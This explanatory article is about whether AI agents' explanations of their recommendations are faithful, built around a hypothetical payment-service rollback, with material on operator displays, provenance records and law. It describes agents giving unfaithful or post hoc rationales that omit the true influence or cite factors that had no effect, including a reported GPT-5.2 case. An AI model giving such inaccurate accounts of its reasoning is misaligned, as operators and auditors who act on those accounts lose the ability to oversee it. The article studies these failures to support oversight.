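# How AI agents explain their recommendations, and how to tell whether the explanations are faithful

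## What an agent's explanation contains and what makes it faithful

An AI agent is software that works through a task in steps. It reads information, calls tools such as a database query or a web search, and then recommends an action or takes one. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that generates text in response to the text it receives. The agent's operator is the person who supervises it and approves, changes or rejects what it proposes.

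An agent can usually give reasons for its recommendation. These tend to read well, but they may not describe what led to the recommendation. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it does. Faithfulness matters because operators act on explanations. An operator who reads that the agent compared the error times with the deployment times will probably not compare them again. If the agent would have recommended the same thing whatever those times were, then in effect nobody has compared them.

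### How an agent reaches a recommendation

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the basic cycle of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message for the user or a request to call a tool. If it requests a tool, the software runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final message. Each new prompt normally contains all of the previous one, so the text grows with every round. The model's context is all the information it is given when it makes a decision.

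Between tool calls, models also write working text, usually called chain of thought. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a model alternate such "thoughts" with actions. A thought changes nothing in the outside world, but it is added to the context and can therefore affect what the model does later.

In the notation of Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, a complete run is called a trajectory, $\tau$. It can be written as one triple for each step, with the final state at the end:

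$$\tau = \big( (s_t, a_t, o_t)_{t=0}^{T-1},\; s_T \big)$$

At step $t$ of a run, the state is $s_t$, and the agent takes an action $a_t$ (often a tool call) and receives an observation $o_t$. The run ends in state $s_T$. Chaduvula and colleagues use "state" to mean the agent's own plan and memory. For an agent that manages live systems, the state should also include the condition of those systems, which the model never receives in full. The model receives only the context $c_t$, which holds the earlier observations, actions and thoughts. Yao and colleagues write the agent's choice as $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, the probability of each action given the context. The choice can therefore depend on anything in the context, including text that nobody meant as evidence, but not on facts about the outside system that never enter it.

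### The release 418 example

A hypothetical incident will make this concrete. At 14:02 a company puts release 418 of its payment service into production. By 14:09 the share of failing payment requests has risen from 0.2% to 4%. An operations agent queries the error metrics, reads the deployment log and opens the runbook, the company's written procedure for incidents. The runbook's rule is to roll back, that is, to return to the previous version, if errors pass 1% within half an hour of a release. The agent also searches the incident archive and finds two earlier cases, release 371 in March and release 402 in June. It then writes to the operator:

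> The error rate rose from 0.2% to 4% within seven minutes of release 418. Releases 371 and 402 showed the same pattern, and a rollback resolved both. I recommend rolling back release 418.

The recommendation also depends on two assumptions the agent has not checked. The first is that the traffic mix, meaning the kinds of payment customers are sending, has not changed. A surge of unusual payments could raise the failure rate even if the release has no fault. The second is that the database migration in release 418, which changed how the service stores its data, can be reversed. If it can't, the old version may be unable to read some of the data, and the rollback could make matters worse.

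A full explanation of the recommendation therefore has four parts, and software can vouch for them to very different extents.

| Part | In the release 418 case | What a software record can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Error metrics, deployment log, runbook | That the agent fetched them, when, and what came back |
| Assumptions | Traffic mix unchanged; migration reversible | That no tool call checked them |
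| Precedents | Releases 371 and 402 | That the agent retrieved both cases, though not that they resemble this one |
| Rationale | The message to the operator | That the model wrote it |

### Trace and rationale

The software record in the table is the trace. The program around the model produces it by logging what the agent read, called, received and did. The model writes the rationale. Operators often see the two side by side and can easily trust them equally.

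Chaduvula and colleagues point out that reasoning text is self-reported and can diverge from what drove the behaviour, especially when tool results or memory dominate later steps. They recommend linking each stated intention to the logged action and the tool output, and disclosing any discrepancy between what the agent said and what it did. This catches fabrication, such as a rationale that mentions a deployment log the agent never opened. But it cannot show whether a log the agent did open affected the recommendation.

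Traces are also incomplete. Bolin shows that in Codex, the model's reasoning comes back as a readable summary with encrypted content, so the user's copy lacks the full text. When a conversation exceeds a set length, the software replaces it with a shorter list of items, and later decisions are based on that list. To reconstruct a decision, an auditor needs the context the agent had at that moment, which can differ a lot from a list of everything it opened during the day.

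A model writes its chain of thought before acting, and the text feeds into the action, but it may not be a faithful explanation of that action. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to someone whose memory resets every ten seconds and who solves a problem on a whiteboard, adding one word per interval. The board carries forward whatever the person needs for the next interval. Much of the mental arithmetic never reaches it, and some of the words may be private shorthand that an onlooker would misread. The writing can therefore be indispensable to the solution and still be a poor account of it. Levy and colleagues conclude that such text is not a faithful explanation, but the analogy by itself shows only that the text isn't guaranteed to be faithful. Experiments are needed to tell whether a particular chain of thought left out something important.

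### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separated two properties that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when, for example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning.

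Suppose that, in the release 418 example, the agent's context also contained a chat message from the engineer on duty: "Probably 418 again, can we roll back?" Suppose too that the agent recommends a rollback whenever this message is present, whatever the deployment log shows, and asks for more diagnostics when it is absent. Every factual statement in the rationale is still true: errors rose after the release, and the two earlier cases ended with a rollback. A good engineer would find the rationale convincing and might have written the same thing. But it is unfaithful because it does not mention the message that produced the recommendation.

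The rollback might be the right decision, but the explanation would still mislead the operator later. Next month an expired security certificate causes the failures, a colleague guesses in the chat that the latest release is to blame, and the agent recommends another rollback with an equally tidy rationale. An operator who had concluded from release 418 that the agent "looks at deployment timing" would be wrong about how it reaches its recommendations.

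The agent in this story gave a post hoc rationalization, a reason supplied for a choice that something else produced. Sometimes the software's design makes this certain, as in the simulation in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026). The program sampled each agent's action separately from the answer the model had written, so the two could disagree. When they did, and other agents were going to see the rationale, the program discarded it and had the model write a new one to fit the action. This happened in 11% of the 92,874 decisions by honest agents in the condition with visible rationales. The new rationales cannot have caused the actions, because they were written afterward. With ordinary agents, timing doesn't establish whether a rationale is faithful, since one written after the action may still name the true cause, and one written before it may have had no influence.

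Evidence that an explanation is faithful has to come from the agent's behaviour or its internals. For instance, one can remove the engineer's message, run the agent again and see whether the recommendation changes. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people who could already see how the model reached its output would not need an explanation. Human judgement measures plausibility instead. Better decisions by people who use the explanations are not evidence of faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the highlights, because sensible-looking ones signal a correct answer, but the highlights would not reflect how the model worked.

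Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation approximates the process it describes and so loses information, which means it will misdescribe that process on some inputs. Because such counterexamples can always be found, every method fails a strict standard. They ask instead for ways to establish that a method is "sufficiently faithful" for use, perhaps for certain models and tasks, or for a range of similar inputs. For example, an operator could still use an operations agent's explanations if they were known to be dependable for failures that follow a release but poor for failures that build up over a week.

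*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) is a later attempt at such a graded measure. It tests how much a model's explanation helps another model predict its answers to slightly different questions. Across 18 models, the explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors. These results show that partial faithfulness can be measured, but they are weak evidence of how agents would score, because the questions were yes-or-no judgements about short descriptions rather than tasks requiring a series of tool calls.

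### Omission and false attribution

An explanation can fail by omission, when it leaves out a factor that affected the recommendation, as the agent's explanation left out the engineer's message. It can also fail by false attribution, when it names a factor that had no effect. If the agent would have recommended the rollback just as readily without releases 371 and 402 in its context, then its sentence about them is a false attribution, even if it describes those releases accurately.

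Mayne and colleagues found both errors in one answer from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. In a traffic dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the pedestrians, the model swerved. Its explanation had cited a principle that did not determine its choice and left out the pedestrians' sex, which changed the choice.

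The two errors naturally occur together, because a reader expects a reason and a false one hides that the true one is missing. An omission hides an influence that the operator might have objected to, such as a colleague's guess in a chat, while a false attribution describes a safeguard that is not working. For example, an operator who believes that the agent weighs past incidents may spend time curating the incident archive for no benefit.

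### Why the model's own account has no special authority

People are often wrong about their own reasons, and an agent may not know its own reasons better than anyone else does either. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected evidence of people's errors. One kind of error is omission, where an explanation leaves out a real influence. In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best, though the pairs were identical. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked. Another is false attribution, where an explanation cites something that had no detectable influence. In a second study, students read a distressing scene from a novel, some of them without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage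 made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read it believed that it had increased the impact.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for their reasons judge which causes are plausible, using theories they share with those around them, rather than inspecting their own thought process. The best evidence for this is a study in which participants read a job applicant's file, rated her, and reported how five features of the file had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such features would affect their own ratings. The reports and guesses agreed closely, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. Both groups were accurate about ratings of intelligence, where common sense about causes is sound, but did badly on ratings of how likeable the applicant was. A correct report therefore doesn't prove that people have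 access to their own thought process, and Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

They acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to err, and that a factor that shifted a choice was not always its main cause, so some participants may have been right to name a different one. The results do not show that people can never report their reasons accurately.

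A language model is in a comparable position. It has learned from human writing which reasons go with which decisions, so it could make a respectable case for a rollback without drawing on how it chose one. Researchers have begun to hold models to the outsider standard. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) compared models' judgements of their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their text is, with the judgements of other models that saw only the prompt and the text. Self-reflection gave no advantage in accuracy, according to the summary in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026). However, Mayne and colleagues found that a model's explanations predicted its behaviour better than explanations by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests some self-knowledge. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel reviewed two prominent lines of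 experiment and concluded that current evidence does not establish that models monitor their own internal states. These findings are compatible, because a model's explanation may carry useful information about its behaviour even if the model did not inspect its internal process to produce it.

The psychologists Ericsson and Simon drew a related distinction when they defended verbal reports. They argued that people may be able to report the information they were using without having access to the process that used it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies this distinction to models. If the same is true of the release 418 agent, its statement that it had the deployment log in view could be reliable even if its statement that the log was the reason for the rollback was not.

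## Choosing what to show the operator

An operator who receives the rollback recommendation can approve it, change it, reject it or investigate further. Each choice requires different knowledge, so a practical test for including an item on the screen is whether it could help the operator choose among the four.

| Choice | What the operator needs to know | For release 418 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | That the action fits the present situation and its worst outcome is tolerable | Release 418 is still live, and the old version can read data written since 14:02 |
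| Change | Which constraints shaped the proposal, and what else is possible | Whether the company can roll back for some customers only |
| Reject | Which facts would make the action wrong | Errors that began before 14:02, or a surge of unusual payments |
| Investigate | What nobody has checked, and what waiting costs | Nobody has checked the migration, and one payment in 25 fails in the meantime |

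Changing a proposal demands the most of operators, because they have to find both a fault in the agent's action and an alternative that works. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, reflects this difficulty in its table of operator responses. The good outcomes are accepting correct advice and replacing wrong advice with a correct action. Accepting wrong advice shows too much trust, and overriding correct advice shows too little. But an operator can also recognize that the advice is wrong and replace it with something equally wrong, for example by restarting the payment servers when the fault lies in the data.

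Chen and colleagues don't expect transparency to raise trust in every case. If an agent is unreliable, a good display should make the operator trust the agent less. How often operators click "approve" is therefore the wrong measure of a display's quality.

### Three levels of transparency

The Army report proposes a model of what an interface should show about an agent. The model draws on the engineer Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and projects what will happen next. It has three levels of information, one to support each of these activities.

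Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. In one of the report's examples, a control screen for unmanned vehicles draws possible routes as dashed lines and makes a line solid once the operator confirms the plan. An operations agent also needs to show which actions are proposed and which are done. By the time it recommends a rollback, it has already made several tool calls, and the operator should be able to see at once that all of them only read data. The surrounding software can get everything in this level from the trace except the agent's goal, which comes from its instructions.

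Level 2 covers the agent's reasoning and the constraints it worked under. In another example, the screen shows several vehicles that could go to a target. Larger icons mark vehicles that would arrive sooner, and more opaque icons mark those better equipped for the task, so the operator can see why the agent passed over the nearest vehicle. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a later account of the model, explains what an operator gains from seeing constraints. If an agent shows that it planned around constraints x, y and z, an operator who knows from an intelligence report that z no longer matters can tell the agent to drop it. Without the display, nobody would notice that an unimportant constraint had made the plan worse. The equivalent constraint for release 418 is the runbook's 1% rule, and an operator may know that the rule predates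 the company's first releases with database migrations.

Level 2 needs more care with language models than it did with the systems Chen and colleagues had in mind. One of their projects was a small robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. A goal-reasoning program generates the robot's states, actions and events and passes the events to the part of the system that explains them, so the displayed reasons can come from the same program that makes the plan. An agent built on a language model usually has no such program. The obvious thing to show at level 2 is the model's rationale, which may not be faithful, so the display should at least mark it as the model's own account.

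Level 3 covers projected outcomes, the likelihood of success and the uncertainty of both. Chen and colleagues warn that people misread probabilities. A rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but the same change in odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks like a fivefold increase. The researchers suggest considering ranges or confidence limits instead of single numbers. For release 418, even a range would be too precise, since two earlier rollbacks are little evidence of how often rollbacks work. It is more honest to say that errors should fall back toward 0.2% if the release caused them and the migration can be reversed.

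People take more risks when a choice is described in terms of losses than when it is described in terms of gains. Chen and colleagues recommend that military displays state the chance of success. An operations display should use the same terms for every option, because describing waiting as "4% of payments lost" and the rollback as "likely to succeed" biases the operator's choice.

The levels are independent, so a display can include one without the others. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator under time pressure may need only the proposed action (level 1) and the projected outcome (level 3). For release 418, that is enough only if the projection includes its uncertainties. "Roll back release 418; errors should return to normal" appears to cover both levels but leaves out the migration.

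### The Minimal Explanation Packet

The transparency model sorts information by subject but has no separate category for evidence that the displayed reasoning is accurate. Chaduvula and colleagues add one in their Minimal Explanation Packet. The packet combines the explanation with the evidence and context behind it, such as retrieved documents, tool results and snapshots of the agent's state. It also includes a verification signal, which gives some indication of how far to rely on the explanation.

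The paper's example is an agent that books flights. The explanation is a record that links the agent's reasoning steps to its actions. The evidence includes the customer's request, the arguments and results of each tool call, and any revisions to the plan. For verification, a grader marks whether the agent followed rules of good conduct, such as using tools correctly, and the software replays the run to check whether the agent behaves consistently.

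These signals don't all verify the same thing. A grader's mark can show that the agent worked badly, but an agent can work well and still misreport its reasons. Consistency under replay doesn't verify the reasons either. If the engineer's chat message caused the rollback recommendation, every replay from the same context will produce the same recommendation with an equally unfaithful rationale. To verify the rationale, the packet needs a signal that shows what influenced the recommendation, such as the result of rerunning the agent without the message.

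### Traces and feature attribution on two benchmarks

Chaduvula and colleagues also compared two ways of explaining why agents fail. Feature attribution scores how much each of a predictor's inputs influenced its output. Trace-based diagnosis searches the log of a run for the point where the agent went wrong.

They began with a task that suits attribution, deciding whether a job advertisement was for an IT position. They altered the advertisements slightly and checked whether the most influential words kept their ranking. The rank correlation, where 1 would mean an identical order, was 0.86 for a simple word-based classifier and 0.61 for a small neural network. So even with one input and one output, the stability of an attribution depends on the model.

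The agent runs came from two benchmarks. TAU-bench Airline has 50 customer-service tasks, such as rebooking or cancelling flights through software tools, and the agent there used OpenAI's o4-mini. AssistantBench has tasks that require browsing several websites, and a GPT-4.1 agent attempted 33 of them. GPT-5 graded each trace without being told whether the run had succeeded. It flagged six kinds of fault: departing from the user's goal, straying from the plan, calling tools incorrectly, choosing unsuitable tools, losing track of the state, and failing to notice or recover from errors.

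On TAU-bench Airline the clearest difference was in state tracking, meaning whether the agent's picture of the situation stayed consistent as the run went on. GPT-5 flagged this fault in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones:

$$\frac{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{failure})}{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{success})}=\frac{0.526}{0.194}\approx 2.7$$

Runs with the flag succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it, a relative drop of 49%. Chaduvula and colleagues describe slow failures, in which the agent works from an outdated constraint or confuses one item with another. Its early steps look reasonable, but a late tool call then does damage that the agent can't repair.

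The size of the effect is uncertain. The percentages are consistent with 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the paper elsewhere reports 22 failures and 28 successes. Either way, the ratio is based on about 16 flagged runs, and state tracking stood out only after six kinds of fault were compared. The pattern did not recur on AssistantBench, where GPT-5 flagged state tracking in 45% of the failures and in one of the two successes. Two successes are too few to tell whether the benchmarks really differ.

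Chaduvula and colleagues used a language model for the grading. They acknowledge that its judgements are subjective, and they report no comparison with human graders. Some flags were also poor indicators of failure. On TAU-bench Airline, GPT-5 flagged incorrect tool calls more often in successful runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%), perhaps because agents that attempt more complicated calls make more small mistakes and recover from them. An operator who saw a warning for every faulty tool call would often stop a run that was going well.

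For the comparison with attribution, the researchers reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no values, one for each fault, and trained a simple statistical model to predict success from them. Attribution ranked departure from the user's goal first, with state tracking and tool correctness close behind. This ranking shows which faults most influenced the model's predictions across all the runs, but it can't show the step where a particular run failed. Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that attribution is useful for summaries but that diagnosis needs traces.

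The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the attribution method worked from GPT-5's summary of the logs instead of the logs themselves, and the summary did not preserve the order of events. A method that scored how much each item in the agent's context influenced its next action might do better. For the trace method, there was no independent record of where each run went wrong, so nobody knows how often GPT-5 identified the right step.

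Even so, the state-tracking result suggests showing the operator what the agent took the state to be and when it last checked. Suppose a second engineer starts rolling back release 418 at 14:10, after the agent has read the deployment log. The agent's context still lists the release as fully live, and its rationale follows sensibly from that. The operator can catch the error only if the display includes both the assumed state and the time of the last check.

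### What to select

The first rule is to show any fact that would change the decision if it were different. These include facts that would change the agent's recommendation, which tests can identify, and facts that would change the operator's decision, which people who know the system have to name. The two groups only partly overlap. An operator might think the engineer's chat message irrelevant, but it has to appear because it influenced the agent. A display built only from what influenced the agent would omit whether the migration is reversible, which the agent never checked and which may be the best reason to refuse the rollback.

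Every item also needs to show its age, which often takes two dates. If the agent fetched a runbook a minute ago but the company last revised it two years ago, the revision date matters more. For measurements, the time of the reading matters most. An error rate of 4% at 14:09 is weak support for a rollback at 14:25 if nobody has checked it since.

The display should also list what the agent looked for and didn't find. *Explainability + Trust*, a design guide from Google's PAIR research group, gives the example of a running app that suggests evening routes. It recommends telling the runner that the app has no data on street lighting, rather than just advising care after dark, because the runner then knows which judgement to make for themselves. Chen and colleagues similarly say their supply robot should notify the operator if it can't determine where it would be sheltered from enemy fire. For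 an agent with search tools, "no evidence of other causes" can mean that it searched and found nothing, that the search failed, or that it never searched. These justify very different degrees of confidence, and the trace can show which one happened.

Rejected alternatives help an operator who wants to change the plan, and Chen and colleagues include trade-offs between alternatives in level 2. But a language model asked afterwards which other options it considered will probably produce a sensible list with a sensible objection to each, whether or not any of them affected its choice. The display should list an alternative as rejected only if the agent's working text or tool calls show that it came up before the recommendation. Otherwise it should state that the agent compared no alternatives, which gives the operator a good reason to think of some.

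Finally, the operator should see which effects can't be undone. An operator loses little by approving a harmless rollback on a poor explanation if it takes a minute to reverse. But if the old version might corrupt payment records, even a good explanation may not be enough without a check. The PAIR guide recommends fuller explanations where the stakes are high, and irreversibility is probably the most useful measure of stakes for an operations agent. Waiting can also have irreversible effects, since customers whose payments fail may not come back, and every minute adds records in the new format that the old version might be unable to read.

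### Full disclosure or a short summary

One reason to show the operator everything is that any selection can hide the item that mattered. An operator can't ask about a chat message they don't know the agent read. If the model that made the recommendation also writes the summary, anything it overlooked when making the recommendation will be missing from the summary too. A complete record also helps readers whose questions nobody can predict, such as an investigator who asks six months later why the agent ignored a particular alert.

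One reason to keep explanations short is that operators have limited attention. Chen and colleagues expect workload to rise with the amount of information on screen, and an operator dealing with failing payments has little attention to spare. Fitting the same information into less space doesn't solve this. Chen and colleagues describe an icon that used panels, colours and positions to show five kinds of evidence about trust. Operators would need long training to read it, and two quite different conditions could look nearly identical. The PAIR guide instead recommends partial explanations that cover what affects the user's trust and decisions, with more detail for those who ask.

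A short summary with detail on demand is the better default for operators, provided the company keeps the full record and doesn't leave the model to choose what to show. The software can make that choice using fixed rules. The first screen should always include any unchecked condition that could make the action irreversible and any item whose removal changed the recommendation. The raw metrics, the runbook text and the full chain of thought can sit behind a click. The user studies covered later address how much operators use such detail.

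### A card for release 418

The card below applies these rules to the example. The right-hand column shows the basis for each line, so that the operator doesn't mistake the model's words for a record. The repeat-run results match the earlier assumption that the engineer's message produced the recommendation.

| Line | Content | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Roll back release 418 of the payment service. The agent has changed nothing so far. | Trace |
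| Situation | Errors at 4% at 14:09, up from 0.2% before the release at 14:02. Release 418 live when last checked, 14:10. | Metrics, deployment log |
| **Not checked** | **Whether the database migration can be reversed.** Whether the mix of payments has changed. | No tool call in the trace |
| **Cannot be undone** | If the migration is not reversible, the old version may damage payment records written since 14:02. Payments that fail during a delay may be lost. | Written in advance by the service's owners |
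| Stated reason | Errors rose within seven minutes of the release. Releases 371 and 402 showed the same pattern. | Model's own account |
| **Influence test** | Without the duty engineer's message ("Probably 418 again"), the agent asks for more diagnostics. Without the deployment log, it still recommends a rollback. | Repeat runs |
| Searched, not found | Any other release since 13:00. | Deployment log |
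| Alternatives | The agent compared none. | Trace |
| Expected result | Errors fall toward 0.2% if release 418 is the cause. | Model's forecast |
| Would change the decision | Errors that began before 14:02; a migration that cannot be reversed. | Written in advance by the service's owners |
| Who can help | The database engineer on call, for the migration. | Staff rota |

The card leads to a different decision from the agent's original message, which gave the operator a tidy argument and nothing to do but agree. With the card, the operator knows to call the database engineer before taking an action that might damage records. The card also shows that the agent has added little to a colleague's guess, so the operator should check the error graph themselves to see whether the rise followed the release.

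The model wrote only the stated reason and the forecast. People who know the payment service wrote the lines on irreversible harm and on what would change the decision, since a team can list these for each service before anything goes wrong. The influence test takes the longest because it requires running the agent again at least once for each item removed, and more often if its answers vary. If there isn't time, the card should read "not tested" instead of omitting the line, because an operator could assume a missing line means the test was passed.

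The last line of the card answers a need that neither the transparency model nor the packet covers. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, divides explanations of AI decisions into six types:

- *rationale*: the reasons for the decision
- *responsibility*: who develops and manages the system, and whom to contact for a human review
- *data*: what data went into the decision, and how
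- *fairness*: the steps taken against bias, and whether the person received equal treatment
- *safety and performance*: the steps taken to make the system accurate, secure and reliable
- *impact*: the effects on the individual and on society

Each type of explanation can cover the process, which is how the organisation built and governs the system, or the outcome, which is what happened in one decision. An operator mostly needs outcomes during an incident, while an auditor needs the process as well. The ICO advises adapting the detail to the audience and considering staff, auditors and the people a decision affects separately. The release 418 card leaves out fairness because a rollback treats all customers alike, but fairness would be essential for an agent that decides whose payments to block.

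### What the law requires when decisions affect people

A company can mostly decide how an agent explains a rollback to its own engineers, but it has less freedom when the agent refuses someone a loan or a contract. Some rules for such refusals in effect require a faithful explanation, while others require only one that people can understand and use.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) now requires both. Article 15(1)(h) gives people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score that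 suggested very good credit and told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The Austrian court hearing her case saw clear signs that this information did not match the profiling behind the refusal.

The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, which means the explanation must be faithful. If the score she received differed from the one used against her, the company would have to explain how it had reached the one used against her. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from this duty. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, and the court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. An agent's full log would presumably fail for the same reason.

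Under the judgment, a national court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which could meet both demands. Such an account reports a counterfactual test to the person concerned, so a company that runs these tests on its agents already has much of the material. A company that simply forwards the model's rationale has no evidence that the rationale describes what the agent "actually applied". If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests on each side.

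The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It doesn't necessarily stop applying when a human has to approve the agent's recommendation. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court treated an automated score as a decision in its own right when the firm that received the score drew strongly on it. Similar reasoning could apply to an operator who approves nearly everything an agent recommends.

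EU governments want to amend the GDPR, but the changes are not yet law. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (November 2026) reports that the member states agreed their position on 21 October. Their text would let organisations treat an access request as excessive if they can show abusive intent, and would reduce some duties to inform people in low-risk situations. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will start once the European Parliament settles its position.

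US credit law requires faithfulness more explicitly. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons, and the regulation's official commentary requires those reasons to describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it rather than substitute a more convincing reason, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness. The rule is less demanding than the GDPR on intelligibility, since the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

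The EU AI Act, by contrast, puts more emphasis on intelligibility than on faithfulness. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, resist relying on it too much, override it and stop it. Neither article expressly requires a stated reason to match the cause of a particular output. Article 86 gives a person affected by certain high-risk decisions the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This also appears to concern intelligibility, but the Court of Justice has read the GDPR's phrase "meaningful information" as requiring accuracy, and it could read Article 86 the same way.

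The EU adopted amendments to the AI Act on 29 June 2026, as the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* notes. They postpone the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in the National Law Review. The earlier date is for listed uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and the later one is for AI built into regulated products. Articles 13 and 14 follow this timetable. It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. It belongs to a separate chapter that the original Act applied from 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. Someone refused a loan by an agent in the EU today can therefore rely more safely on the GDPR than on Article 86.

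## Recording the data consulted and testing whether it was used

When an agent writes that it "consulted" the deployment log, it can be making any of four claims, and each needs its own evidence. An operator will usually assume that the log affected the recommendation.

| Claim | What would establish it | For the deployment log |
|---|---|---|
| The log was available | The agent's tools and permissions at the time | The agent had a tool for reading the log |
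| The agent retrieved it | A recorded call and its result | The tool returned the newest entries at 14:10 |
| It was in the context | The saved text that the software sent to the model | The entry for release 418 was in that text |
| It influenced the action | Runs with the log removed or changed | The agent recommends a rollback with or without it |

The software around the model often drops some of the retrieved material before it reaches the model's context. Suppose the search of the incident archive returned 40 cases and the software passed on only the two best matches, releases 371 and 402. A trace that listed only tool results would make it look as if the agent had weighed all 40 incidents.

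None of the four claims establishes that the item was a good reason for the action. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, distinguishes influence from support. A false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. A document can also support an action that it had no part in producing.

### What a trace must hold

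To reconstruct a decision, an auditor has to rebuild the agent's context and send it to the same model again. The trace therefore needs to include the exact arguments of every query, because they determine what the agent could have found. For example, a search limited to releases of the payment service would not return a release of the fraud-checking service that handles the same payments. The agent could then report "No other release since 13:00" based on its search results, even if the fraud-checking service had been released since then.

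The record also needs the exact result, with its time and version. Many monitoring systems average their older readings, so if someone runs the query again next month, the spike to 4% may come back as 2.5%. For documents, the software can save a copy, or at least a fingerprint, which is a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if even one character changes. A matching fingerprint shows that the runbook on file today is the one the agent read, but if the fingerprints differ, only a saved copy can show what the old version contained.

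The trace has to record the context as the software assembled it, including the instructions, the tool descriptions, anything from memory and the order of the parts. It also has to record the model's exact version and settings, such as the temperature. The model name in the request may not identify the version, because a provider can direct one name to different versions over time.

### Standards for provenance

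Provenance is the recorded origin of a piece of data and the steps by which it reached a decision. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, published a general vocabulary for it in W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013). The vocabulary has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent, in this vocabulary, is anything that bears responsibility for an activity, including a person or a company. In shorthand, part of the release 418 decision looks like this:

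```
used(model call 7, deployment log as of 14:10)
wasGeneratedBy(recommendation, model call 7)
wasAssociatedWith(model call 7, operations agent)
```

The words "as of 14:10" matter because entities have fixed aspects. In W3C's example, a car driven from Boston to Cambridge may count as two entities, the car in Boston and the car in Cambridge. Likewise, the log at 14:10 and the log at 14:20 are different entities, and the agent received only one of them.

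A further relation, `wasDerivedFrom`, links an output to an input that affected it. Derivation requires a process to use the input and then produce the output, but W3C warns that this is not sufficient. A painter may mix some paint and never apply it to the canvas, and people would not normally say that the painting derives from that paint. The standard doesn't specify how to establish that an input affected the output, so a program that writes `wasDerivedFrom` for everything in the context records influence that nobody has tested.

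*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the vocabulary to agents built on AI models. It has types for the AI agent, each tool execution, each model call, the prompt, the response, and the model with its provider and temperature. Developers add a line of code to each tool function to record its inputs and outputs, and they send model calls through a wrapper that saves the prompt and response.

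The researchers applied this to a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, a physics model predicts the results of different control settings and a scoring program rates them. An agent then asks GPT-4o to choose, and each decision goes into the context for the next layer. A print can have thousands of layers, so one bad choice can affect many later ones. With the whole chain in one graph, an engineer can trace a flawed layer back through the decisions and sensor readings that preceded it. An operations team could trace the same kind of graph forward. If someone discovers that the archive's account of release 402 is wrong, a query can find every later recommendation that had that account in its context.

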